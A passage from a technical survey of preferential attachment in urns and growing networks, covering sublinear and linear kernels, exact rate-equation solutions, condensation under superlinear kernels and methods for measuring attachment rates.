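At or below γ = 1/2, a competitor eventually overtakes the leader, but this can take a long time. Oliveira calculated how the time to the first overtaking depends on t, the number of units at the start, when one of two competitors begins with a fixed share above one half. If γ is below 1/2, the time grows as t raised to the power 1 + 1/(1 − 2γ). At γ = 0.25 this is t³, so a market that starts twice as large takes eight times as long. At γ = 0.4 it is t⁶, so the same market takes 64 times as long. At exactly γ = 1/2, the time grows exponentially with t. A company's decades-long lead in its market is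 therefore weak evidence of strong feedback, since a large early lead can last that long even at γ = 0.4.

The same threshold appears in growing networks. *Random networks with sublinear preferential attachment* (Dereich and Mörters, 2008) studies a network in which each newcomer may link to any number of older nodes, with probabilities set by a linear or sublinear kernel. It proves that if the sum of 1/A(k)² is finite, one node, called a persistent hub, eventually takes the lead in links and keeps it forever. If the sum is infinite, no node stays in first place, and the lead tends to pass to later and later arrivals. Arrival order then stops mattering, since for any two given nodes the chance that the older one has more links tends to 1/2.

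The threshold is the same for networks as for urns, even though a leader in an urn competes with a fixed number of rivals and a leader in a network keeps facing new ones. Above the threshold, most newcomers start too far behind to catch up. Dereich and Mörters needed the kernel to be concave, meaning that its slope never increases as k grows. *Persistence of hubs in growing random networks* (2020) dropped this condition for the results on when a persistent hub appears.

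### Linear feedback with and without newcomers

A persistent leader in a network need not have a large share, because newcomers can dilute it. *Generalizations of Polya's urn Problem*, by Chung, Handjani and Jungreis, covers both the urn and the case with newcomers in one model. Each new ball starts a new bin with probability p. Otherwise it goes to an existing bin, chosen with probability proportional to the number of balls in it raised to the power γ. At γ = 1 this is Simon's rule, with bins in place of words.

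Let γ = 1 and suppose that the leader has a share s of n balls. It gets the next ball with probability (1 − p)s. Its average share after that ball is

s × [1 − p/(n + 1)]

If p = 0, this is the Pólya urn, and the average share stays at s. If p is constant and above zero, the losses p/(n + 1) shrink only as fast as 1/n, so their sum grows without limit, which is why the first word's share in Simon's model falls towards zero.

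A leader's share falls substantially only if newcomers keep arriving. If ten new bins open at once in an urn of 10,000 balls and no others follow, they take about 0.1% of the balls between them and on average keep that share, so the old leader's share barely changes. As with Yule's beetles, even an endless stream of newcomers leaves the early arrivals a lasting share if it thins out fast enough. The table follows a leader as the urn grows from 100 balls to a million, with γ = 1 throughout.

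| Chance p that the next ball starts a new bin | New bins in that period | Part of its share that the leader keeps on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1/√n | About 2,000 | 82% |
| 0.1 | About 100,000 | 40% |
| 0.5 | About 500,000 | 1% |

In the second row, new bins keep appearing forever, but the leader's average share would never fall below about 82% of its starting value, because the losses p/(n + 1) now shrink as n^(−1.5) and have a finite sum.

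When γ is above 1, one bin comes to dominate even if new bins keep appearing. Chung and colleagues proved that if each new ball starts a new bin with constant probability p, the chance that it either does so or goes to the dominant bin tends to 100%, much like condensation in growing networks. The dominant bin's share of all balls therefore tends to 1 − p. If one ball in ten starts a new bin, the dominant bin ends up with about 90% of the balls at any γ above 1, whereas at γ = 1 new bins arriving at the same rate eventually reduce every bin's share to nothing.

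## 2000–2001: the exact solution for linear and sublinear kernels

Barabási and Albert had calculations for growing networks at γ = 0 and γ = 1, but only simulations in between. In 2000 Krapivsky and colleagues found an equation that works for any kernel. They counted how many nodes have each degree and worked out how one new node changes those counts, whereas the mean-field method follows a single node as it ages.

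### The rate equation

Let N(k) be the number of nodes with degree k, and let t be the number of nodes so far, which rises by one with every newcomer. On average, N(k) changes at the rate

dN(k)/dt = (k − 1)^γ N(k − 1)/M_γ − k^γ N(k)/M_γ + [1 if k = 1, otherwise 0]

The term with k − 1 is the gain when the newcomer links to a node with k − 1 links, which then has degree k. The term with a minus sign is the loss when a node with k links receives another and moves up to k + 1. The bracket stands for the newcomer itself, which arrives with one link and so adds only to N(1). M_γ is the kernel summed over all nodes, and dividing by it turns the weights into probabilities.

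In the ten-node example from the first section, the degrees add up to 18, which is M_γ at γ = 1. The newcomer links to one of the six degree-1 nodes with probability 6/18 and to one of the two degree-2 nodes with probability 4/18. On average, then, N(2) rises by 6/18 − 4/18 ≈ 0.11 and N(1) rises by 1 − 6/18 ≈ 0.67. N(5) falls by 5/18 ≈ 0.28 on average, because the only node with five links may get a sixth.

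The equation gives averages and leaves out random variation, which matters little for common degrees. Krapivsky and Redner (2023), in *The Magic of Networks Grown by Redirection*, calculate that at γ = 0 the number of nodes with a single link has a variance of one twelfth of the network's size. A network of a million nodes therefore has an average of 500,000 such nodes, with a standard deviation of about 290. Random variation matters much more for the few nodes with the most links.

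The equation is hard to solve because M_γ depends on every N(k) at once. But M_0 is the number of nodes, t, and M_1 is the sum of their degrees, 2t. For γ between 0 and 1, M_γ must lie between these two values, so Krapivsky and colleagues set it equal to μt in a large network, where μ is a constant between 1 and 2.

### Solving the linear kernel

With γ = 1, μ is 2. Each N(k) grows in proportion to t, so N(k) = n(k)t, where n(k) is the fraction of nodes with degree k. Putting this into the rate equation makes t cancel. For k = 1 it leaves n(1) = 1 − n(1)/2, so n(1) = 2/3. For larger k it leaves

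n(k) = [(k − 1) n(k − 1) − k n(k)]/2

and collecting the terms with n(k) gives

n(k) = n(k − 1) × (k − 1)/(k + 2)

So n(2) is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, n(3) is 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15, and so on. When all these factors are multiplied together, most of them cancel, and the result is

n(k) = 4/[k(k + 1)(k + 2)]

For large k this is close to 4/k³, so ν = 3, as in the mean-field calculation.

Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Samukhin independently solved the linear case in *Structure of Growing Networks*, letting each new node make m links. For large k, the fraction of nodes with k links is approximately 2m(m + 1)/k³ in their solution, whereas the mean-field method gives 2m²/k³. The mean-field method therefore undercounts highly linked nodes by half at m = 1 and by about 9% at m = 10.

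### Solving sublinear kernels

For γ below 1 the same steps work, with μ still unknown. The solution is easiest to read as a series of hurdles. Of the nodes that have reached degree j, the fraction that have already gone on to degree j + 1 is

j^γ/(j^γ + μ)

At γ = 1, 33% of nodes that reach one link go on to gain another, as do 83% of those that reach ten links and 98% of those that reach a hundred. At γ = 0.5, where μ is about 1.33, the figures are 43%, 70% and 88%. More nodes get a second link than under the linear kernel, but fewer of the well-connected ones gain another. At γ = 0, half of the nodes that reach any given degree gain no more links.

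A node with more than k links has cleared k hurdles, so the fraction of such nodes is a product:

1/[(1 + μ/1^γ)(1 + μ/2^γ) … (1 + μ/k^γ)]

This also determines μ. Because the average degree is 2, the fractions of nodes with more than one link, more than two, more than three and so on must add up to 1, and only one value of μ satisfies this condition. Krapivsky and colleagues found no simple formula for μ, but numerically it rises smoothly from 1 to 2 as γ goes from 0 to 1.

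To see how the product behaves for large k, take its logarithm. The logarithm of 1 + μ/j^γ is close to μ/j^γ when j is large, so the product is roughly

exp[−μ(1/1^γ + 1/2^γ + … + 1/k^γ)]

If γ is below 1, the sum in the exponent grows as k^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), and the fraction of nodes with more than k links falls roughly as

exp[−μ k^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)]

This is a stretched exponential with a = 1 − γ. At γ = 1 the sum grows only as ln k, so the exponential becomes exp(−2 ln k) = k^(−2), which is the power law again.

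This sum appeared earlier as the total of the average waits, which decides whether an urn has a strong monopoly. For γ above 1 the sum stays finite, so the product would leave a fixed fraction of nodes above every degree, however large, and the assumption that M_γ grows in proportion to t fails.

Replacing the logarithm by μ/j^γ leaves out smaller terms, the largest of which add up to a multiple of 1/1^(2γ) + 1/2^(2γ) + … + 1/k^(2γ). When γ is above 1/2, this sum approaches a finite limit as k grows, so it only changes a constant factor. When γ is 1/2 or less, the sum keeps growing and alters the shape of the tail somewhat. Further corrections start to matter as γ falls to 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The leading term is the same stretched exponential in every case.

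### The largest node

In a network of t nodes, the largest degree is roughly the k at which t times the fraction of nodes above k equals one. Krapivsky and Redner used this criterion, and with the product above it gives these values:

| γ | 1,000 nodes | 1 million nodes | 1 billion nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 48 | 96 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 380 | 2,600 |
| 1 | 43 | 1,400 | 45,000 |

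With the linear kernel, the largest degree grows as the square root of t. The 1,400 links at a million nodes exceed the oldest node's average of 1,000 because the largest node is whichever early node gained the most links by chance. For γ below 1, the largest degree grows only as a power of the logarithm, (ln t)^(1/(1−γ)). At γ = 0.5, a network has to grow from a million nodes to a billion for its largest degree to double. Dereich and Mörters later proved that the degrees of individual nodes grow as this power of the logarithm in their own model, where new nodes can make any number of links.

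The rows for 0.9 and 1 are similar at a thousand nodes but differ by a factor of 17 at a billion. A slightly sublinear kernel therefore makes the largest node much smaller only in a very large network. The size of the largest node is weak evidence about the kernel. Krapivsky and Redner found that the citation count of the most cited of 783,339 papers, 8,904, was consistent with both γ ≈ 0.86 and a power law with ν ≈ 2.5.

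### Exponents other than 3

The linear attachment model of 1999 always gave ν = 3, but measured exponents ranged from 2.1 to 4. The general solution removed this discrepancy. In it, a power law requires the kernel to be linear only for large k. The kernel's values at small k can be anything, and they determine the exponent.

Suppose that A(k) approaches k for large k. The hurdle calculation still applies, with μ now standing for the average of the kernel over all nodes. The fraction of nodes with more than k links falls as k^(−μ), so

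ν = 1 + μ

Most nodes have only one or two links, so μ depends heavily on the weight of these small nodes. Krapivsky and Redner worked out a case in which only a single value changes: A(k) = k for every k from 2 upwards, while A(1) is some other number α. The exponent is then

ν = [3 + √(1 + 8α)]/2

| Weight α of a node with one link | Nodes with one link | ν | Largest of a million nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
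| 3/8 | 80% | 2.5 | about 7,600 links |
| 1 | 67% | 3 | about 1,400 links |
| 3 | 50% | 4 | about 230 links |

Each hub keeps the same weight throughout this table. But giving one-link nodes more weight diverts links from the hubs, and the effect is large because there are so many one-link nodes. Depending on α, the exponent can take any value above 2.

Adding a constant w to the kernel has a similar effect. With A(k) = k + w, the average weight is 2 + w, so ν = 3 + w, where w can be any number above −1. The constant is Price's head start for new papers, written in different notation. Dorogovtsev and colleagues found the same dependence and asked why most real networks have exponents between 2 and 3 if every value above 2 is possible.

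This sensitivity surprised physicists, who are used to exponents that do not depend on small details. Gabel and Redner (2012), in *Sublinear but Never Superlinear Preferential Attachment by Local Network Growth*, call the power law fragile because of it. The stretched exponential is more robust, since its form depends only on how the kernel behaves for large k. The review *The shortest path to complex networks* says that a power law requires a linear preference function, and suggests that linear preference is widespread in real networks.

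After this, linear attachment was known to be able to produce any exponent above 2, a range that includes most of the measured ones. An exponent of 2.1 or 4 was therefore no longer evidence against linear attachment, but it was only weak evidence for it.

### Linear attachment without knowing any degrees

The solution also made it harder to believe that a lasting power law could come from millions of web authors or scientists weighing up popularity. Because even γ = 0.95 eventually bends the tail downwards, their choices would have to produce an exponent of exactly 1. Vazquez's objection that newcomers don't compare all the nodes also applies.

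In 2001 Krapivsky and Redner analysed a rule, called redirection, that avoids both problems. Each node has one outgoing link, made when it arrived, to a node called its target. A newcomer picks an existing node uniformly at random, then links to that node with probability 1 − r or to that node's target with probability r. They had in mind a lazy author who cites some papers after reading them and copies other references from those papers' lists.

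Take a node with degree k in a network of N nodes. One of its links is its own outgoing link, so the other k − 1 come from nodes that have it as their target. The newcomer can reach it in two ways:

- It picks the node directly and stays there, with probability (1 − r)/N.
- It picks one of the k − 1 nodes that point to it and follows the link, with probability r(k − 1)/N.

The total is

[1 − r + r(k − 1)]/N = (r/N) × [k + (1/r − 2)]

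The factor r/N is the same for every node, so the kernel is A(k) = k + w, where w = 1/r − 2. At r = 1/2, w is zero and the kernel is exactly k. In a network of 1,000 nodes, a node with eight links then gets the next link with probability 1/2,000 + 7/2,000 = 8/2,000. This is its degree divided by the sum of all degrees, apart from a negligible correction for the start of the network.

From ν = 3 + w it follows that

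ν = 1 + 1/r

The exponent is 5 if newcomers follow a link a quarter of the time, 3 if they do so half the time, and about 2.1 if they do so 90% of the time. Simon's formula for words is the same, with r replaced by the probability of repeating an old word.

This rule answers the objection about exactness well. The kernel is linear for every r between 0 and 1, because the number of routes to a node is the number of links that point to it, so γ equals 1 without any tuning. Changing r only changes the constant w. Simulating the rule also takes little compute, since each new node takes two operations regardless of the network's size.

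Other local rules work in a similar way. Vazquez describes a surfer who follows a random hyperlink from the current page with probability q, otherwise jumps to a random page, and sometimes creates a link to a visited page. On average, a page gains links at a rate that rises linearly with the number of links pointing to it, and the exponent is ν = 1 + 1/q, regardless of how often the surfer creates links. This calculation is approximate because it assumes that every linking page gets the same average number of visits. Proteins can also gain links when genes are copied. If a protein interacts with eight others, it gains a new partner whenever the gene for one of the eight is duplicated and the copy keeps the interaction.

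All of this depends on newcomers following every link with the same probability, whatever node it leads to. Gabel and Redner instead had newcomers follow a link to a node of degree b with probability b^(γ−1). At γ = 0.5, a newcomer would follow a link to a node with four links half of the time, and to a node with a hundred links a tenth of the time. A node of degree k has k − 1 links pointing to it, so for large k its chance of receiving a redirected link grows as k × k^(γ−1) = k^γ, and the kernel is sublinear. They confirmed this by growing 100 networks of 100 million nodes each. The power law therefore disappears even if newcomers are only mildly less likely to follow links to high-degree nodes, so redirection makes a linear kernel plausible but doesn't show that any real network has one. They also argue that no such rule can make the kernel superlinear, because a newcomer can reach a node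 with k links from at most k neighbours, and can't follow any of those links with a probability above 1.

Whether links have a direction also matters. Suppose that each newcomer lands on a random node and always links to a random neighbour of that node, regardless of direction. In simulations from Krapivsky and Redner's 2023 article, such networks develop several hubs, each with a fixed fraction of all the nodes attached to it. Nearly all other nodes have one link. A newcomer that lands on one of these must link to its only neighbour, so a hub with k of them attached gets the next link with a probability of about k/N, which is close to its current share of the nodes. This is much like the Pólya urn, where early luck produces large shares that last. The effect seems to disappear if newcomers sometimes link to the node they land on instead.

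### Proofs, from trees to communities

The physicists' solution assumed that M_γ settles down to μt and that averages describe a large network. Mathematicians proved the linear case first. According to Rudas's *Random tree growth with general weight function* (2004), Bollobás, Riordan, Spencer and Tusnády defined the model exactly in 2000 and proved that ν = 3, with a formula that holds uniformly for degrees up to n^(1/15) in a network of n nodes. For a million nodes that bound is about 2.5, so the theorem describes the limit of very large networks. Móri independently proved the result for trees, where each new node makes one link.

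Both proofs required an exactly linear kernel. Rudas extended the result for trees to kernels A(k) that behave like k^γ for large k, with 0 < γ ≤ 1. The fraction of nodes that receive at least k links falls as exp(−c[1/A(1) + … + 1/A(k)]), where c is a constant. The rate equation had already produced the same sum.

Rudas, Tóth and Valkó strengthened this in *Random Trees and General Branching Processes*, with a method much like the clocks for urns. In their model, every node attracts newcomers independently at rate A(k), so the number of nodes grows exponentially, at rate μ. As with Yule's genera, most nodes are young, and the age of a randomly chosen node is exponentially distributed with rate μ. A node that has reached degree j gets to j + 1 if its next link, which arrives at rate j^γ, comes before we observe the node. The probability of this is j^γ/(j^γ + μ), the fraction in the hurdle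 calculation. At γ = 1, nodes multiply at rate 2 and a node's links at rate 1, so Yule's formula 1 + g/s gives 1 + 2/1 = 3.

These proofs rely on the network being a tree, but in many real networks, such as friendships, old members also link to each other. *A scaling limit for the degree distribution in sublinear preferential attachment schemes* (Choi, Sethuraman and Venkataramani, 2014) studies a network in which a newcomer arrives with probability p at each step, and otherwise two existing nodes, both chosen by the kernel, are linked. It proves that for sublinear kernels the fraction of nodes with each degree settles at a fixed value. The result also covers the bins of Chung and colleagues, who had left the sublinear case open. For the linear kernel, earlier work had given ν = 1 + 2/(2 − p), which lies between 2 and 3. Links between old nodes are therefore one possible answer to Dorogovtsev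 and colleagues' question about the exponents of real networks.

Networks with more than one kind of node are harder to analyze. In *Sublinear Multi-Type Preferential Attachment*, Ben-Hamou, Broutin and Cazaux (November 2026) considered two communities, A and B. Each new node joins one of them at random. With a fixed probability it links inside its own community, and otherwise it links to the other one. It attaches to a node there with probability proportional to k^γ. The clocks are no longer independent, because the rate at which a node gains links depends on the total weight of its community, which changes as the whole network grows.

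Earlier authors had solved the two-community model at γ = 0 and at γ = 1. Ben-Hamou and colleagues proved that the fraction of nodes with each degree in each community also converges when γ is below some positive threshold. If the communities are equally likely and equally inclined to link to each other, their proof works for γ below 1/7. They conjecture that the result holds up to 1, but even this symmetric case remains unproved between 1/7 and 1.

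## 2000–2017: superlinear kernels and condensation onto one node

When γ is above 1, the total weight M_γ grows faster than the number of nodes. Krapivsky and colleagues found that one node, the hub, then ends up linked to almost every other node, and almost all the others have only that one link. In this state, called condensation, the hub holds a fixed fraction of all links, however large the network grows. They compared it to the setting of a gel, in which small molecules join into a single one that spans the container.

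### Why one node gets nearly all the links

A network of t nodes again has about t links, and its degrees add up to about 2t. No node can have more than t links, so each node's weight k^γ is at most t^(γ−1) × k, and M_γ is at most 2t^γ.

To show that M_γ doesn't grow more slowly than t^γ, Krapivsky and colleagues considered the chance that every newcomer so far has picked the same node. In a network of j nodes, that node has about j links and gets the next one with probability j^γ/M_γ. If M_γ grew more slowly than t^γ, these probabilities would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible.

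With M_γ close to t^γ, the rate equation becomes easy to solve one degree at a time. For nodes with one link it is

dN(1)/dt = 1 − N(1)/M_γ

Since N(1) is at most t, the second term is at most about t^(1−γ), which shrinks towards zero. Almost every newcomer therefore adds a one-link node without turning another one into a two-link node, and N(1) is close to t. For nodes with two links, the main term is the gain from one-link nodes:

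dN(2)/dt ≈ N(1)/M_γ ≈ t^(1−γ)

If γ is below 2, integrating this gives

N(2) ≈ t^(2−γ)/(2−γ)

The number of two-link nodes grows as t^(2−γ), which is slower than t, so these nodes make up a shrinking fraction of the network. Each further link multiplies the count by t^(1−γ), apart from a constant, so N(k), the number of nodes with k links, grows as t^(k−(k−1)γ). Once this exponent is negative, N(k) stays bounded.

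The degrees add up to 2t. The one-link nodes account for only t of this and the nodes with a few links add very little, which leaves nearly t link ends for a bounded number of highly connected nodes. An even split between two of these nodes is unstable when γ is above 1, so one node must have about t links. Its weight alone is then about t^γ, which agrees with the estimate of M_γ.

Suppose γ = 1.6 and the network has a million nodes. M_γ is about 4 billion, nearly all of it from the hub. The one-link nodes have a combined weight of only a million, so a newcomer picks one of them about once in 4,000 times. The formula for N(2) gives 10^2.4/0.4, or about 630 nodes with two links. Roughly one or two dozen nodes have three or more links. The hub has more than 999,000 links, compared with about 1,400 for the hub under the linear kernel.

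### The sequence of transitions

At γ = 1.6, the number of two-link nodes grows without limit, as t^0.4, but new three-link nodes eventually stop appearing, as they do whenever γ is above 3/2. The probability that a newcomer gives a two-link node its third link falls as N(2)/M_γ, or t^(2−2γ). At γ = 1.6 this is t^(−1.2), and the probabilities for all future newcomers add up to a finite number. At γ = 1.4 it is t^(−0.8), and the probabilities add up to infinity, so three-link nodes keep appearing.

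Each of the other degrees has a similar border. Krapivsky and Redner describe an infinite sequence of these borders, at γ = 1 + 1/m for every whole number m, which gives 2, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on. The table gives examples from between the borders.

| γ | Degrees that ever more nodes reach | Growth of the counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | t |
| 1.6 | 1 and 2 | t, t^0.4 |
| 1.4 | 1 to 3 | t, t^0.6, t^0.2 |
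| 1.3 | 1 to 4 | t, t^0.7, t^0.4, t^0.1 |

Exactly at a border, the number of nodes with the highest of these degrees grows as the logarithm of t. For example, with γ = 2 and a million nodes, only about 14 nodes have two links.

The transitions above γ = 1 get closer together as γ approaches 1, where the hub loses its dominance. They change the network much less than the transition at γ = 1 does. They affect how many small nodes gain a link or two, but the hub receives nearly all the links on either side of each transition.

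### The first node may receive every link

Above γ = 2, even two-link nodes stop appearing, so only a finite number of links, possibly zero, ever go to a node other than the hub.

Suppose that N newcomers have all linked to the first node. It then has N links, and there are N other nodes with one link each. The first node receives the next link with probability

N^γ/(N^γ + N) = 1/(1 + N^(1−γ))

For this to continue forever, it must happen at N = 1, N = 2, N = 3 and so on, so the probabilities multiply:

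P = 1/(1 + 1^(1−γ)) × 1/(1 + 2^(1−γ)) × 1/(1 + 3^(1−γ)) × …

P is positive if γ is above 2, because the sum of the terms N^(1−γ) is then finite, and zero otherwise. At γ = 3, P equals π/sinh π, or about 27%.

This is the chance for one particular node. The network starts with two linked nodes in identical positions, so the chance that one of them gets every later link is twice as high, 54%. That chance is 82% at γ = 4, 22% at γ = 2.5 and about 1 in 12,000 at γ = 2.1. Krapivsky and Redner call a node linked to every other node in an infinite network a "bible".

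Two competitors in an urn with γ = 2 also have a 54% chance of ending in a total monopoly. In that urn, the leader has one rival with a weight of 1, while in the network it has N such rivals, because every newcomer becomes a competitor. The formula above shows that the extra rivals have the same effect as lowering γ by one, which is why the two probabilities match. A total monopoly is therefore possible in an urn at any γ above 1, but in a growing network only if γ is above 2.

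### What mathematicians proved

The physicists had not proved any of this rigorously. In 2017, Sethuraman and Venkataramani's *On the Growth of a Superlinear Preferential Attachment Scheme* identified two steps that the original argument had assumed. The first is that M_γ/t^γ tends to 1. The second is that the rate equation can divide the average number of nodes of each degree by the average total weight, when the correct quantity is the average of the ratio. The two can differ because networks with the same γ vary a lot while they are small. Some already have a dominant node, and others have several moderately large ones.

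Averages can also be misleading. A few exceptional networks could make the average number of three-link nodes grow without limit, even if the number stayed small in almost all the others.

In 2005, Oliveira and Spencer's *Connectivity transitions in networks with super-linear preferential attachment* had already proved much of this by a different method. They used the clocks from the urn, but each new node also starts its own clock. For γ above 1, the network becomes infinite in a finite time.

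The borders arise because later nodes have less time to attract links. When the hub has n links, its clock has about n^(1−γ)/(γ−1) units of time left before it explodes. A node that arrives at this point has only that long to attract a newcomer, so its chance of ever getting a link from one is roughly proportional to n^(1−γ). A node's descendants are the nodes that link to it, the nodes that link to those, and so on. The chance that a node arriving at this point gets at least k descendants is roughly proportional to n^(−k(γ−1)). The sum of these chances over all arrivals is finite if k(γ − 1) > 1, or equivalently γ > 1 + 1/k, and then only a finite number of nodes ever get k or more descendants.

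Oliveira and Spencer also showed that the infinite network has a finite, irregular core left over from the early period, which includes the hub. Everything else hangs from the hub in small pieces. At γ = 1.6, there are infinitely many single nodes and infinitely many pairs, in which one node links to the hub and the other links to the first. Almost all nodes with two links are therefore hub neighbours that each attracted one newcomer. Between γ = 4/3 and 3/2, there are also infinitely many three-node pieces in each of the two possible arrangements.

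Any finite tree has a positive probability of being the core, and so does any node in it of being the hub. The first node therefore has an advantage, but another node can still become the hub. Someone who knows γ can predict almost the entire shape of the network without knowing which node will be at the centre. *On the largest common subtree of uniform attachment trees* (2026) uses this regularity to compare two superlinear networks that grow independently. Each contains a very large star, so the largest tree that fits inside both grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

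The proof works for any positive kernel that stays within constant factors of k^γ for large k, so condensation depends less on the kernel's exact form than the power law of the linear case does. But Oliveira and Spencer did not address how fast the number of nodes of each degree grows.

Sethuraman and Venkataramani supplied these growth rates. They first showed that the largest degree eventually exceeds t raised to any power below 1, such as t^0.99. This makes the total weight large enough to limit how many other nodes can get several links. Only a finite number of nodes can then get an unlimited number of links, and the clock argument proves that exactly one does. The hub's degree divided by t therefore tends to 1, as does M_γ/t^γ. The physicists' formulas for N(k) hold in every individual network with probability one, as well as on average.

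They also calculated how much the counts vary by chance. In the example with γ = 1.6 and a million nodes, the number of two-link nodes is approximately normally distributed around 630, with a standard deviation of about 25. The hub's degree varies by about the same amount in the opposite direction, because almost every link the hub misses turns a one-link node into a two-link node.

Other mathematicians have since studied kernels that are not close to any power of k. *A star is born* (2024) gives conditions under which a single node of unlimited degree emerges even if the kernel is barely superlinear. In *Explosion and non-explosion in pure birth Crump-Mode-Jagers branching processes* (2026), Galganov and Ilienko show that with A(k) = k log k every node keeps gaining links forever, much as every competitor does in an urn with that feedback. They also constructed a kernel that jumps between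 1 and extremely large values. It produces an endless chain of nodes instead of a hub, and no node gets infinitely many links. They could not find a steadily rising kernel that does this, so the exception probably has little practical importance. Differences in node quality can also cause condensation, even with a linear kernel.

### A superlinear model of the Internet

A successful model of the Internet made it less clear that condensation can easily be ruled out in real networks, even though few of them consist of one hub and many nodes with a single link each.

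*Accurately modeling the Internet topology* (Zhou and Mondragón, 2004) uses a map of the Internet from April 2002. Each of its 11,122 nodes is a network run by a single operator, such as an Internet provider or a university. The degrees follow a power law with ν ≈ 2.22, and the largest node has 2,839 links, which connect it to about a quarter of the others. In Barabási and Albert's linear model, the largest node in a network of this size has 292 links. Adding links between old nodes, with the kernel still linear, raises this to 700.

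Zhou and Mondragón first tried a fixed exponent of γ = 1.15 in the model with additional links. The largest degree was then about right, but the biggest nodes had too many links to each other. Among the best connected 1% of nodes, 42% of all possible pairs were linked, compared with 27% in the real Internet. They got a better match with a kernel whose power rises with k:

A(k) = k^(1 + 0.048 log₁₀ k)

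The power is 1 for a node with one link, 1.1 for a node with about 120, and 1.17 for the largest node on the map. With this kernel, the largest node had 2,785 links on average, and 30% of the node pairs in the top 1% were linked. The degree distribution also closely matched the real one.

Zhou and Mondragón conceded that some of this was unsurprising, because they had designed the model to reproduce it. But the model also matched other features, such as the average number of steps between two nodes, which was 3.14 in the model and 3.13 on the map. The version with a linear kernel and additional links had already reproduced the exponent of 2.22, and 32% of the pairs in its top 1% were linked. The case for a superlinear kernel therefore depends mainly on the few largest nodes.

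The good match was paradoxical because, according to the theory, a superlinear kernel cannot produce a power law. This kernel eventually becomes steeper than k^γ for any fixed γ, so a network that kept growing by this rule should condense.

### Long regimes before condensation

In *Scale-free networks as preasymptotic regimes of superlinear preferential attachment*, Krapivsky and Krioukov (2008) explained how superlinear attachment can produce scale-free networks even though the theory predicts condensation onto one node. That prediction applies in the limit of infinite size, and a slightly superlinear network can grow far beyond any realistic size before it gets close to that limit.

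In a fully condensed network with t nodes, the chance that the next new node links to a one-link node instead of the hub is roughly t^(1−γ). Condensation is nearly complete only where this chance is small.

| γ | 10,000 nodes | 1 million nodes | 1 billion nodes | Nodes needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 63% | 50% | 35% | 10^40 |
| 1.1 | 40% | 25% | 13% | 10^20 |
| 1.2 | 16% | 6% | 1.6% | 10^10 |
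| 1.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.003% | 10^4 |

At γ = 1.1, a newcomer to a network of a million nodes still has a 25% chance of linking to a node with almost no links instead of the hub. Reducing this chance to 1% would take 10^20 nodes, more than any real network will ever have. At γ = 1.5, 10,000 nodes are enough.

Newcomers on the Internet usually bring more than one new link. Krapivsky and Krioukov found that this can't permanently restore the power law, but it does change the final state. If every newcomer must link to two different nodes, only one link can go to the first hub, and the other goes to a second hub. Nearly all the remaining nodes then have two links, one to each hub. With m links per newcomer, there are m hubs. The result that one node gets nearly all the links therefore assumes that each newcomer adds only one.

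Condensation is much slower when each newcomer brings more than one link. Krapivsky and Krioukov calculated the fraction of nodes with exactly three links at γ = 1.15, which should tend to zero as the network grows. If newcomers bring one link each, the fraction is about 24% in a network of 10,000 nodes and falls to 1% at around 10^8. If they bring two, the formula gives 98% at 10,000 nodes. The formula assumes that the fraction is small, so 98% is not a believable estimate, but it does show that such a network is far from condensation. The fraction is still 12% at 10^10 nodes and reaches 1% only at about 10^17.

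They checked these calculations with simulated networks of up to 100,000 nodes. At γ = 1.15, the fraction of three-link nodes hardly changed with network size, whether newcomers brought one link or two. With more links per newcomer, the degree distributions on logarithmic axes were straighter and changed less as the network grew. At γ = 3 and one link per newcomer, every simulated network of 100,000 nodes was a perfect star.

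Larger simulations show that the change near γ = 1 is gradual. Atwood, Ribeiro and Towsley (2014), in *Efficient Network Generation Under General Preferential Attachment*, grew 100 networks of a million nodes for each of several exponents and measured the fraction of links that involve the largest node. In an infinite network, condensation begins as soon as γ exceeds 1, but in these simulations the change from a power law to a star was spread out between γ = 1.0 and 1.2. Their model differs somewhat from the one above, since its links have a direction and some of them connect two old nodes. The range still agrees with the table, where the chance of missing the hub at a million nodes falls from 50% at γ = 1.05 to 6% at γ = 1.2.

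Krapivsky and Krioukov argue that the kernels of real networks therefore don't have to be exactly linear. A slightly superlinear kernel produces something close to a power law for as long as anyone is likely to observe the network, so a power law can't show whether the network will eventually condense. Their explanation shows that the Internet map is compatible with a superlinear kernel, but not that the Internet has one.

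The largest fortunes roughly follow a power law, known as the Pareto distribution. Krapivsky and Krioukov ended their paper by asking whether this power law, too, could be a temporary stage of superlinear growth, with a shrinking middle class as one of its effects.

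## 2001 onwards: measuring kernels in networks and in wealth

It is hard to estimate γ from a degree distribution when γ is near 1, as Krapivsky and colleagues found with citations. γ has a much larger effect on the rates at which nodes gain links. A node with 1,000 links gains new ones 1,000 times as fast as a node with one link if γ is 1, but only about 250 times as fast if γ is 0.8. To measure these rates, researchers need to know when each link appeared, and from about 2001 they had this information for several large networks.

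### Counting new links between two dates

The simplest method uses a map of the network at one date and a list of the links that appear soon afterwards. Suppose that 1,000 papers have 2 citations each on 1 January and 10 papers have 20 each. Over the year, the little-cited papers receive 500 new citations and the well-cited ones receive 50. The little-cited papers receive more in total only because there are so many of them; they gain 0.5 citations each, while the well-cited papers gain 5 each. The well-cited papers started with ten times as many citations and gained ten times as many per paper, so γ is 1. If they had received only 25 new citations in total, they would have gained five times as many per paper, and γ would be log 5/log 10, or about 0.7.

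Jeong, Néda and Barabási, in *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks*, used this method on four networks. They counted new links over one year at a time, because a node's chance of getting a link depends on the total weight of all nodes, which changes as the network grows. But few nodes have many links, so one year of data is very noisy at high degrees. To reduce the noise, they added up the measured rates from the lowest degree to k. If the rate scales as k^γ, this running total scales as k^(γ+1), so its slope on logarithmic axes is 1 without preference and 2 with a linear kernel.

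Each point on the running-total curve includes all the points before it, so an error at low degrees carries over to high ones, and the curve looks smoother than the data justify. Golosovsky (2018), in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth*, adds that the running total exaggerates the head start of nodes without links, because gains are whole numbers, mostly small with a few very large ones. The alternative is to group nodes with similar degrees and average their gains. Perc (2014), in *The Matthew effect in empirical data*, reviewed both methods and thought the arguments for averaging were stronger.

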